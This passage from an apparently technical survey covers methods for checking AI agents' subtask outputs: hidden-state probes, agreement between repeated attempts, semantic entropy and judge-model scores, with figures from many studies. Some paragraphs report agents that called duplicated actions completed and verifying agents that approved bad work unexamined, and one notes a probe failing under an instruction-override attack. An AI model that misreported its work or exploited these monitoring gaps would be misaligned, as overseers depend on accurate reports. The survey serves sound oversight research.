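Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the models' estimates either. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work began, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, one agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because it might not find the exact name of an internal option. Another agent put it at 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed. Estimates did fall during the work. Claude's average dropped from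 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it dropped somewhat more on tasks that the agent went on to solve than on those it didn't.

Asking a reviewer to look for bugs instead of giving a verdict produced better estimates. In one case, a reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave the same fix a 25% chance. This prompt reduced ECE for all three models. It raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but not for GPT, and none of these changes was statistically significant. It also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Stated confidence is therefore cheap only if the executor gives it without investigating first, because an agent that investigates works more like a judge.

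### Linear probes on hidden states

A probe predicts correctness from the executor's hidden states, not from what the executor writes about itself. The developer runs the executor on many subtasks, saves a hidden state h for each output, labels each output correct or incorrect, and fits a vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a bias b. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h = (0.8, −0.5), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.3, then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the probe gives this output a 69% chance of being correct. A probe is itself a small learned verifier, and its score can also be a feature in a larger one.

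In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on tool calls. They gave 750 function-calling problems to each of 18 open-weight models and probed the hidden state at the last token of each call. Among the models that got more than 80% of calls right, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Probes did best in the middle to late layers, and those on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion.

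AUROC also stayed above 0.75 for many models when the probes were tested on kinds of error missing from their training data. For example, a probe might be trained on wrong values and missing arguments, then tested on invented tool names and arguments of the wrong type. The probes are useful because a format check can't catch a wrong value in the right format. However, the samples were small. A model that is right more than 80% of the time makes fewer than 150 errors on 750 problems, and only 30% of the problems were held back for testing, so each probe was tested on fewer than about 45 errors.

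*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from probes with one extra layer. Their accuracy was 86%, 73% and 74% on three models, while checking whether three repeated attempts agreed was about 94% accurate on each. The 74% is lower than the 83% a system would have scored by accepting every call, since only 333 of that model's 2,000 calls were wrong. The probe caught more of this model's wrong calls than the agreement check did (62% against 45%), but it caught fewer on the other two models.

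Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the intermediate answers a reasoning model reaches while working through a problem. Nearly all probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on new problems from the dataset they were trained on, and the best exceeded 0.9. The next table shows how the probe for one model with 8 billion parameters performed on other datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics sets of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic consists of logic puzzles. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets.

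| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K worked well on MATH, and vice versa. On AIME, which had only 30 test problems, the probes could still partly rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but the probabilities they gave were inaccurate. The model's intermediate answers were right 77% of the time on MATH but only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH probably greatly overestimates how many AIME answers are correct. A probe trained on GSM8K did little better than chance on the logic puzzles.

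### The case for internal signals

The best argument for internal signals is that they are available first. Token probabilities exist as soon as the last token appears, and a probe adds little more than one weighted sum, whereas a test needs a finished output and a judge needs another model call. Healy and colleagues' probe takes its input from the same computation that generates the tool call, so the system can block the call, ask the user or have the executor try again before the tool runs. This matters most for actions that the system can't undo.

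*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that probes can warn of failure early. The study ran three small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs per model in each environment. At each round, it trained a probe to predict whether the run would fail, and tested it only on tasks not seen in training. A baseline predictor used log-probabilities and visible behaviour, such as output length and error messages. The baseline was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth, when over a third of the runs had already ended. The probe did at least as well in the first round as the baseline did in any round, and adding the baseline's features to the probe did not improve it.

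Reading hidden states can take extra work. Yeats and colleagues generated the calls with fast serving software that exposed only the last layer, so they had to pass the finished text through a second copy of each model to get the other layers. Ruan and colleagues also replayed their runs. Developers who rent a closed model usually can't access its hidden states, so they have to rely on stated confidence and whatever token probabilities the provider returns.

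### What a probe may be detecting instead

A probe can score well by detecting hard tasks instead of wrong outputs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, because in most pairs of a failed and a successful run, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful run from the easy one. Within either task, the predictor gives every run the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

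They then trained probes on hidden states from the first ten turns of runs by two models, each of which had attempted 500 software tasks ten times. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The same hidden states revealed almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. A probe read early in the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. When the comparison was limited to attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the probe was indistinguishable from chance.

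If a probe detects only that a subtask is hard, it gives a second attempt the same low score as the first, even if the second is correct. A system therefore couldn't use the score to check a retry, though it could still use it to send hard subtasks straight to a stronger model. Ruan and colleagues' use of unseen tasks doesn't rule out this explanation, since a probe can recognise that a new task is hard. Yeats and colleagues had only one call per problem from each model, so every comparison behind their AUROC was between different problems, and the result could also reflect difficulty.

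The two negative results, however, concern forecasts made early in a long run. A subtask verifier usually reads a finished output, when there is more to detect. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes applied before the model had written any answer beat chance on trivia questions but performed poorly on mathematics, where the result depends on work the model has yet to do.

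Even with finished outputs, much of what a probe detects in a model's hidden states may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe on finished mathematical reasoning with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models they tested, against 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. The advantage was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference.

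The probe also missed some kinds of error more than others. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong solutions by restarting the model from different points and checking whether it could still reach the right answer. With the larger model and a cut-off of 0.5, the probe accepted 47% of the wrong solutions that had stayed recoverable throughout and 81% of those in which one step had put the right answer out of reach, such as a sign error that the model then builds on consistently. The probe was still well calibrated overall, which was possible because wrong solutions were a minority.

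A probe may not even beat the simpler signals. In Bhandari and Lingthep's runs without an attack, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.70, lower than token entropy's for each of the three models, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the probe, which had only about 340 training examples per model and read the hidden state just before the model wrote the call, while entropy covered the call itself. When an attacker tried to override the agent's instructions, the probe's AUROC on the largest model fell to 0.431, worse than chance, while entropy's stayed at 0.758, a statistically significant difference. Bhandari and Lingthep did not establish the cause. The probe had learned only from ordinary runs, so its weights may not have fitted the hidden states that the attack produced, a problem entropy could not have because it has no fitted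 weights.

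## Agreement between repeated attempts

In Healy and colleagues' tests, probes on hidden states were less accurate than a simpler check, which ran the executor three times and compared the results. Sampling agreement turns that check into a score. The developer gives the executor the same subtask several more times, with enough randomness for its outputs to differ, and counts how many of them match the original:

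agreement = repeated outputs equivalent to the first ÷ all repeated outputs.

A verifier can score an output by how well it agrees with repeated attempts at the same subtask, because an executor that is guessing will probably guess differently next time. Computing the score requires only the outputs, so it also works with closed models.

### Five more subtractions

Suppose the executor of the first duck-egg subtraction returns 13, and five more attempts return 13, 13, 12, 13 and 13. Four of the five match the original output, so its agreement is 0.8. If the original output had been 12, its agreement with the same five attempts would have been 0.2.

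Five attempts give only a rough estimate of how often an executor returns the same answer. If four of the five agree, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5), or about 0.18, and halving it would take 20 attempts. If all five agree, the formula misleadingly gives an error of zero. An executor that returns a particular answer only 55% of the time will still return it in all five attempts about one time in 20.

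In the earlier token example, the executor wrote 13 with probability 0.75 and 12 with probability 0.20. If the system accepted an output only when at least three of five new attempts matched it, it would reject a correct 13 about 10% of the time and accept a wrong 12 about 6% of the time.

### When two outputs count as the same

When the answers are numbers, a short program can check whether two attempts agree. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, used a parser that takes the number after an answer marker, or the last number in the output if there is no marker, and removes any commas. Outputs it can't parse don't count as agreeing. Such a parser can still pick the wrong number. For example, it would take the 4 from "13 eggs are left, and she bakes with 4", even if the answer was meant to be 13.

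Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. They test for this with a small language model trained to detect implication, which matched manual labels 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

They use these groups to define semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings:

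SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, but the first two mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is only 0.33. A developer without token probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. The five subtractions, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, have a semantic entropy of 0.50.

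Semantic entropy describes the subtask rather than one output, as agreement does. The entropy is 0.50 whether the executor originally returned 13 or 12, so it can show that the subtraction is risky but not which answer to keep.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a probe trained on hidden states. Some errors came from how the method grouped answers by meaning. For example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although either would have answered the question.

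No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they return the same output for every valid input. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore runs the programs on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. If two programs disagree on an input that has one right output, at least one of them is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports that treating any such disagreement as a sign of error detected more than two thirds of incorrect programs.

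When nobody can run the code, a language model can judge whether two programs would behave the same. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *Functional Entropy*. They scored each original program by the share of ten samples judged equivalent to it. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 on Python problems, but only 0.62 to 0.69 on Java. Semantic entropy based on a text-implication model was close to chance in almost every setting, because that model put nearly all the programs in one group.

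### From answers to actions

Two runs of an agent can reach the same answer through different actions, or describe the same actions in different words, so some measures compare the actions themselves. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) defines several. They could be used, for example, to compare an original run of search, retrieve, finish with a repeat of search, search, retrieve, finish.

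- First-action agreement is 1, because both runs began with a search.
- Action-set agreement divides the number of action types the runs share by the number that appear in either. It is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.
- Action-order agreement is 1 minus the number of edits that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. It is 1 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.75.
- Outcome agreement is 1 if a judge model decides that both runs achieved the same result.

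The developer averages each measure over the repeats. The first three measures don't use an action's arguments, so a search for the wrong person counts the same as a search for the right one.

Across repeated attempts at a task, an agent's tool arguments vary more than its sequence of tool calls. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences were most alike and 61.2% of the time otherwise, while argument similarity did not significantly predict success. The link between tool sequences and success is partly due to the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if it had called the required tools. Much of the variation in arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice"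 in a search that ignores capitals, but in a subtraction a different argument usually means a different answer.

### Ten runs of the same question

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how well disagreement predicts failure. The agent had tools to search document titles, retrieve a document and submit an answer. It worked on 200 HotpotQA questions, which each require combining facts from two relevant paragraphs mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total.

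Mehta measured the share of runs that gave the most common answer, the entropy of the answers, and the number of distinct action sequences. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the most common answer was wrong, using whichever measure did best for each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct sequences per question | Accuracy with 2 or fewer sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Best measure | AUROC |
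|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | Answer entropy | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | Answer entropy | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | Answer entropy | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | Action sequences | 0.78 |

Disagreement was a useful warning for three of the models and a weak one for Claude, the most consistent of the four. Choosing the best measure for each model afterwards probably makes all four figures look better than they should. The figures also apply to the most common of ten answers, whereas a subtask verifier has to judge one particular output. If that output is 12 and most repeats return 13, strong agreement among the repeats is evidence against the output.

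Hard questions account for some of the effect because they produce both more disagreement and more errors. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

For 100 of the questions, Mehta also compared the agreement between five runs with the model's stated confidence. After each run, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

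| Model | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Agreement did better for all three models, and adding stated confidence didn't help. The advantage may not hold elsewhere. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five other models on customer-service and tool-use tasks and asked each model to assess the record of its own run. With the best measure of each type chosen in each setting, the average AUROC was 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for agreement between actions, which required three extra runs.

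Agreement was more useful for deciding which questions to answer than for improving the answers. Taking the majority of three answers raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama reached 87% to 88% accuracy on the 54% to 62% of questions they answered. Gemini reached only 73.4%, barely above its usual accuracy. Its answers often agreed when they were wrong, and its actions were a better indicator of errors.

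Agreement is informative only after the agent finishes its runs. Whether the runs still matched at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Mehta also ran the models on 50 software tasks and found the same ranking by consistency, but most of those runs had no success labels, so the results don't show whether agreement predicts correct code.

Sampling settings can produce agreement by themselves. Gemini repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs until Mehta changed a second setting that controls randomness. A verifier trained before such a change would give the wrong weight to agreement afterwards.

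### The same mistake every time

Suppose the executor of subtask 2 counts the eggs in the muffins as "eggs eaten". It subtracts 7 from 16 and returns 9. If it makes the same mistake in five more attempts, the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, but the output is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and state that it doesn't help with systematic ones.

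Language models often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which students sampled models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was then wrong 36% of the time. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so the larger model's greater consistency was misleading. A few of the questions may have faulty reference answers, which would inflate these error rates.

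Using a different model for the repeated attempts helps only partly. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as Ding would expect by chance.

Agreement also becomes less informative as executors become more consistent. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) took five samples of each tool call from five models and found that the AUROC of agreement fell steadily towards chance as the samples matched more often. On one set of tool-calling problems, all the samples matched about 95% of the time. The calls in that 95% all have the same agreement score, so agreement can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

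### Subtasks with many correct answers

Agreement can also be low when every output is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If an executor names the Royalists half the time and the Parliamentarians the other half, each answer gets an agreement of about 0.5, and the semantic entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two meanings.

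One study compared questions that have one right answer with versions that accept any of several. It measured how well each signal picks out the outputs to reject, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. Averaged over five models, the result fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy, which measures agreement between repeated answers, and from 0.611 to 0.262 for the model's stated confidence. Accepting several answers therefore weakens stated confidence as well as agreement.

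Answers may also overlap without being equivalent. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second but not vice versa, so a test that requires implication in both directions counts them as disagreeing.

Long reports are hard to compare because two good reports may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer every question three more times. A planner could check a child agent's report on a codebase in the same way, though this would take many more model calls. It could also compare only the facts that the next subtask needs.

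### Cost and side effects

Five repeats of each duck-egg subtask would add 20 executor calls to the original four. If the executors are agents, each repeat is a full agent run. The extra computation is hard to justify if other signals already reveal most errors, and the agreement features in Sung and colleagues' VeriLA contributed only slightly.

Developers can reduce the number of samples. In the code experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, five samples were nearly as informative as ten. Developers can also stop sampling as soon as the answers agree. In a simulation on Ding's data, this cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without raising the error rate.

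Like the repeated continuations used for labelling, repeated attempts are unsafe when an action can't be undone. Five repeats of a subtask that sends an email would send five more emails. The agent's own report may not reveal the damage. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied agents that repeated an action after a fault left it unclear whether the first attempt had worked. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking the system's state before retrying greatly reduced duplicates, but this doesn't make sampling agreement safe, because that method requires repeating the subtask.

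Side effects can also distort the score. If the first run books a meeting room, the second finds it taken and does something else, so the two runs disagree although neither made a mistake. Giving each run its own copy of the environment avoids this, where such copies exist.

A system can measure agreement between sampled actions without carrying them all out. The executor proposes the same tool call several times, the system compares the tool names and arguments, and at most one call runs. *Proxy Confidence* measured agreement this way. This method covers only one step at a time, because the next action depends on what the current one returns. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the record of a run fixed and resampled only the next action, agreement had an AUROC of at most 0.588. They tested one small model on airline bookings and used the success of the whole run as the label, so the result may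 understate how well agreement predicts whether a single call is correct.

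## Judge scores and outside evidence

Token probabilities and repeated attempts both come from the executor, so neither gives much warning when the executor confidently makes the same mistake every time. A judge model might detect the mistake, and so might a program that inspects the file or database the executor was supposed to change. A learned verifier can use either result if it is given as a number.

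### Turning a verdict into a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for one overall score, say from 1 to 5, but such scores are coarse. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of agent runs on command-line tasks. In each pair, one run had succeeded and the other had failed. When they used only the whole number the judge wrote, 27% of the pairs tied.

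More information is available just before the judge writes its score, when it assigns a probability to each possible score. A developer who can read these probabilities can compute the expected score:

expected score = Σ p(v) × v,

where p(v) is the probability of score v. Suppose a judge rates two answers to the first duck-egg subtraction.

| Answer | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
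|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 12 (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.9 |

Both answers would probably get a 5, but their expected scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.875 and 0.725. Like other judge scores, these are not probabilities that the answers are correct.

Expected scores removed the ties in Kwok and colleagues' test. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful run got the higher score, rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score tokens in the calculation increased from 1 to 20. Averaging 16 judgments instead of using one also raised accuracy, from 74.7% to 77.5%.

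Breaking a tie can also put the wrong run first. Kwok and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect run of an agent that had to speed up a database query, and scored the pair 100 times. Whole-number scores ranked the correct run first 12 times, tied 88 times and never ranked the wrong run first. Expected scores on the same five-point scale ranked the correct run first 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. A 20-point scale improved this to 77 and 23. If a tie counts as half a win, as it does in AUROC, the three methods score 56%, 69% and 77%, so the finer scores were better, but by less than eliminating 88 ties suggests.

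These results also come from a judge that saw both runs in the same prompt, whereas a subtask verifier often has only one output to judge. The scores may also cluster in a narrow range. When Sun and colleagues ran the same method with a different model that wrote its scores as text, 139 of 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. A learned verifier can rescale such scores, but differences of a few hundredths may be mostly noise.

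A developer can also ask for a separate score on each criterion, as Sung and colleagues do in VeriLA. Kwok and colleagues used three criteria: whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors. Scoring on a single criterion gave a pairwise accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%. Separate scores are better for a learned verifier, because averaging lets a perfect format make up for a missed requirement.

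Judges are fairly reliable on single criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 criteria that people had marked as met or unmet. The highest balanced accuracy (the mean of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria) was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding runs, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%. The coding runs were about seven times as long as the reports, which may explain the lower figure. Accuracy also varied by type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on how a coding agent had planned its work but 72.1% on how it had used its tools.

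### Several signals from one judge call

A judge's written explanation provides information beyond its verdict. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had a judge break an output into claims, check each one against a source document and then answer yes or no. A program extracts three signals from the written analysis. Suppose the executor of "identify operands" returns 16, 3, 4 and a price of $3 instead of $2, and the judge finds that the problem supports the first three numbers but not the price, yet approves the list anyway.

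- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict. Three of the four do, so it is 0.75.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, which is also 0.75 here.
- Evidence grounding is the share of the judge's quotations that really occur in the source, weighted by length. If the judge quotes two phrases of equal length and has made one of them up, it is 0.5.

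If the judge had correctly rejected the list, the alignment would have been only 0.25, because one wrong number makes the whole list of four wrong. A correct verdict can therefore have low alignment. Qi and colleagues combine the three signals with four simpler ones, such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words, in a logistic regression fitted to verdicts known to be right or wrong.

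The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether GPT-4.1 mini's verdict was right.

| Material | Probability of the "yes" or "no" token | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| General claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Scientific claims checked against abstracts | 0.51 | 0.91 |

The token probability was useless because it exceeded 0.999 in over 99% of cases. Kwok and colleagues got useful information from the same kind of probability, probably because several scores on a 20-point scale can be reasonable, whereas a yes or no at the end of a written analysis mostly repeats the analysis's conclusion.

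VERDI estimates whether the judge's verdict is right, so a learned verifier would need both the verdict and the confidence to predict whether the executor's output is correct. A doubtful "yes" would then count for less than a firm one. VERDI's signals also require an analysis with clear factual steps. On a company's own check for exaggerated promises, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

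### Agreement bias

Judges approve agents' work too often. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They collected about 1,300 runs by agents that operated websites and desktop software. Scripts with access to each environment's final state marked the runs as successes or failures. The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Partial success counted as failure.

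Andrade and colleagues say in summary that failure detection was as low as 50%, but it was lower still for several of the weaker models. The table shows five of the 14 configurations they tested. The last two columns show the same models' results with a remedy described below.

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Failures caught, with remedy | Successes accepted, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
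| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 96% | 51% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 96% | 65% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

A rejection from such a judge is much more reliable than an approval. On the desktop tasks, a judge that reasoned before answering accepted 97% of successes and caught 63% of failures. Out of 100 runs, 22 would have succeeded and 78 failed, so the judge would accept about 21 successes and 29 failures. More than half of the runs it approved would be failures, compared with about 99% of those it rejected. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in ten command-line agents that checked their own solutions. When one of these agents reported an error, the error was real about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed the agents'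 checks.

As with overconfident agents, training on labels corrects only the average. A learned verifier would learn that approved desktop runs succeed about 42% of the time, but it would need another feature to tell which of them failed.

The usual fixes for a noisy judge did little. On the web tasks, taking the majority of several judgments raised failure detection only from 47% to 48%. When Andrade and colleagues repeatedly sampled judgments of failed web runs, only 48% were correct, so the majority was often wrong too. Removing the middle option, which forced the judge to choose between success and failure, lowered detection to 36%. The bias also appeared across 28 prompt templates.

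The bias toward approval was worse for weaker judges and for runs by stronger agents, whose failures presumably look more like successes. Using a judge stronger than the agent reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Using a judge from a different model family isn't enough either, since GPT-4.1 and the Qwen models also over-approved runs by an agent built on Gemini.

The remedy, self-grounded verification, has the judge write down what a good solution should involve when it has seen only the task and the opening screenshot. The judge then evaluates the run with that description in its prompt. For "buy the cheapest phone case", the description might include sorting the results by price, so the judge would be less likely to approve an agent that bought the first case it saw. For the same reason, Rosset and colleagues had their verifier write its criteria before seeing the run.

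Self-grounded verification raised failure detection for every model, by up to 25 percentage points, but the judges also accepted fewer successful runs. Some of those rejections are defensible. For example, if an agent picks the first phone case without checking that it is the cheapest, and it happens to be, the benchmark's script passes the run but the stricter judge rejects it. Supervision by the stricter judge also helped the web agent more, raising its success rate from 45% to 54%, compared with 46% under an ordinary judge.

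The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning. They found 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the possible types of error, both with a 20% false alarm rate. With a prompt that asked specifically about omissions, they found 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. *TeamBench* (2026) examined 384 cases in which a verifying agent had accepted bad work. Some verifiers approved the work without looking at any evidence, some repeated the executor's claim that it was complete, and others started editing it instead of judging it.

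Some judges approve less readily. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took computer tasks that people had confirmed as successful and slightly altered the end state, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Their judge accepted 12% of these near misses and 94% of harmless variants, such as a resized window. It lists the task's key requirements and then picks out the screenshots relevant to them, which may explain why it did better than most of the judges in Andrade and colleagues' study. The test was also easier in one way, because the agents hadn't made the errors themselves and so the record contained no plausible but mistaken reasoning that might have persuaded the judge.

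### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge is likely to approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on over 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

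Shared mistakes also limit the value of a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation ρ between its members' errors:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found a correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 judges. At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

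The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member got 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Kohli chose items on which human annotators often disagree and counted the majority opinion as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

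Other panels show the same loss. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses, and in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel checked product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
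| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three strongest models in the table were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one of the datasets, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They came from three different companies, so using judges from different providers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

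A panel's effective number doesn't determine its accuracy. The *SynthAVE* panel had a low effective number but still beat each of its members. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to six strong ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models on their own.

A second judge's score often adds little to a learned verifier that already uses the first judge's score. A regression can give redundant scores less weight, but it can't detect an error that every judge missed. To catch such errors, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion of the same text.

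### Reading the report or inspecting the result

Suppose an executor has to save a list of prices to a file and reports that it has done so. If the write failed without an error message, a verifier that opens the file could detect that the prices are missing, while a judge that reads only the report could check only whether it is clear and plausible.

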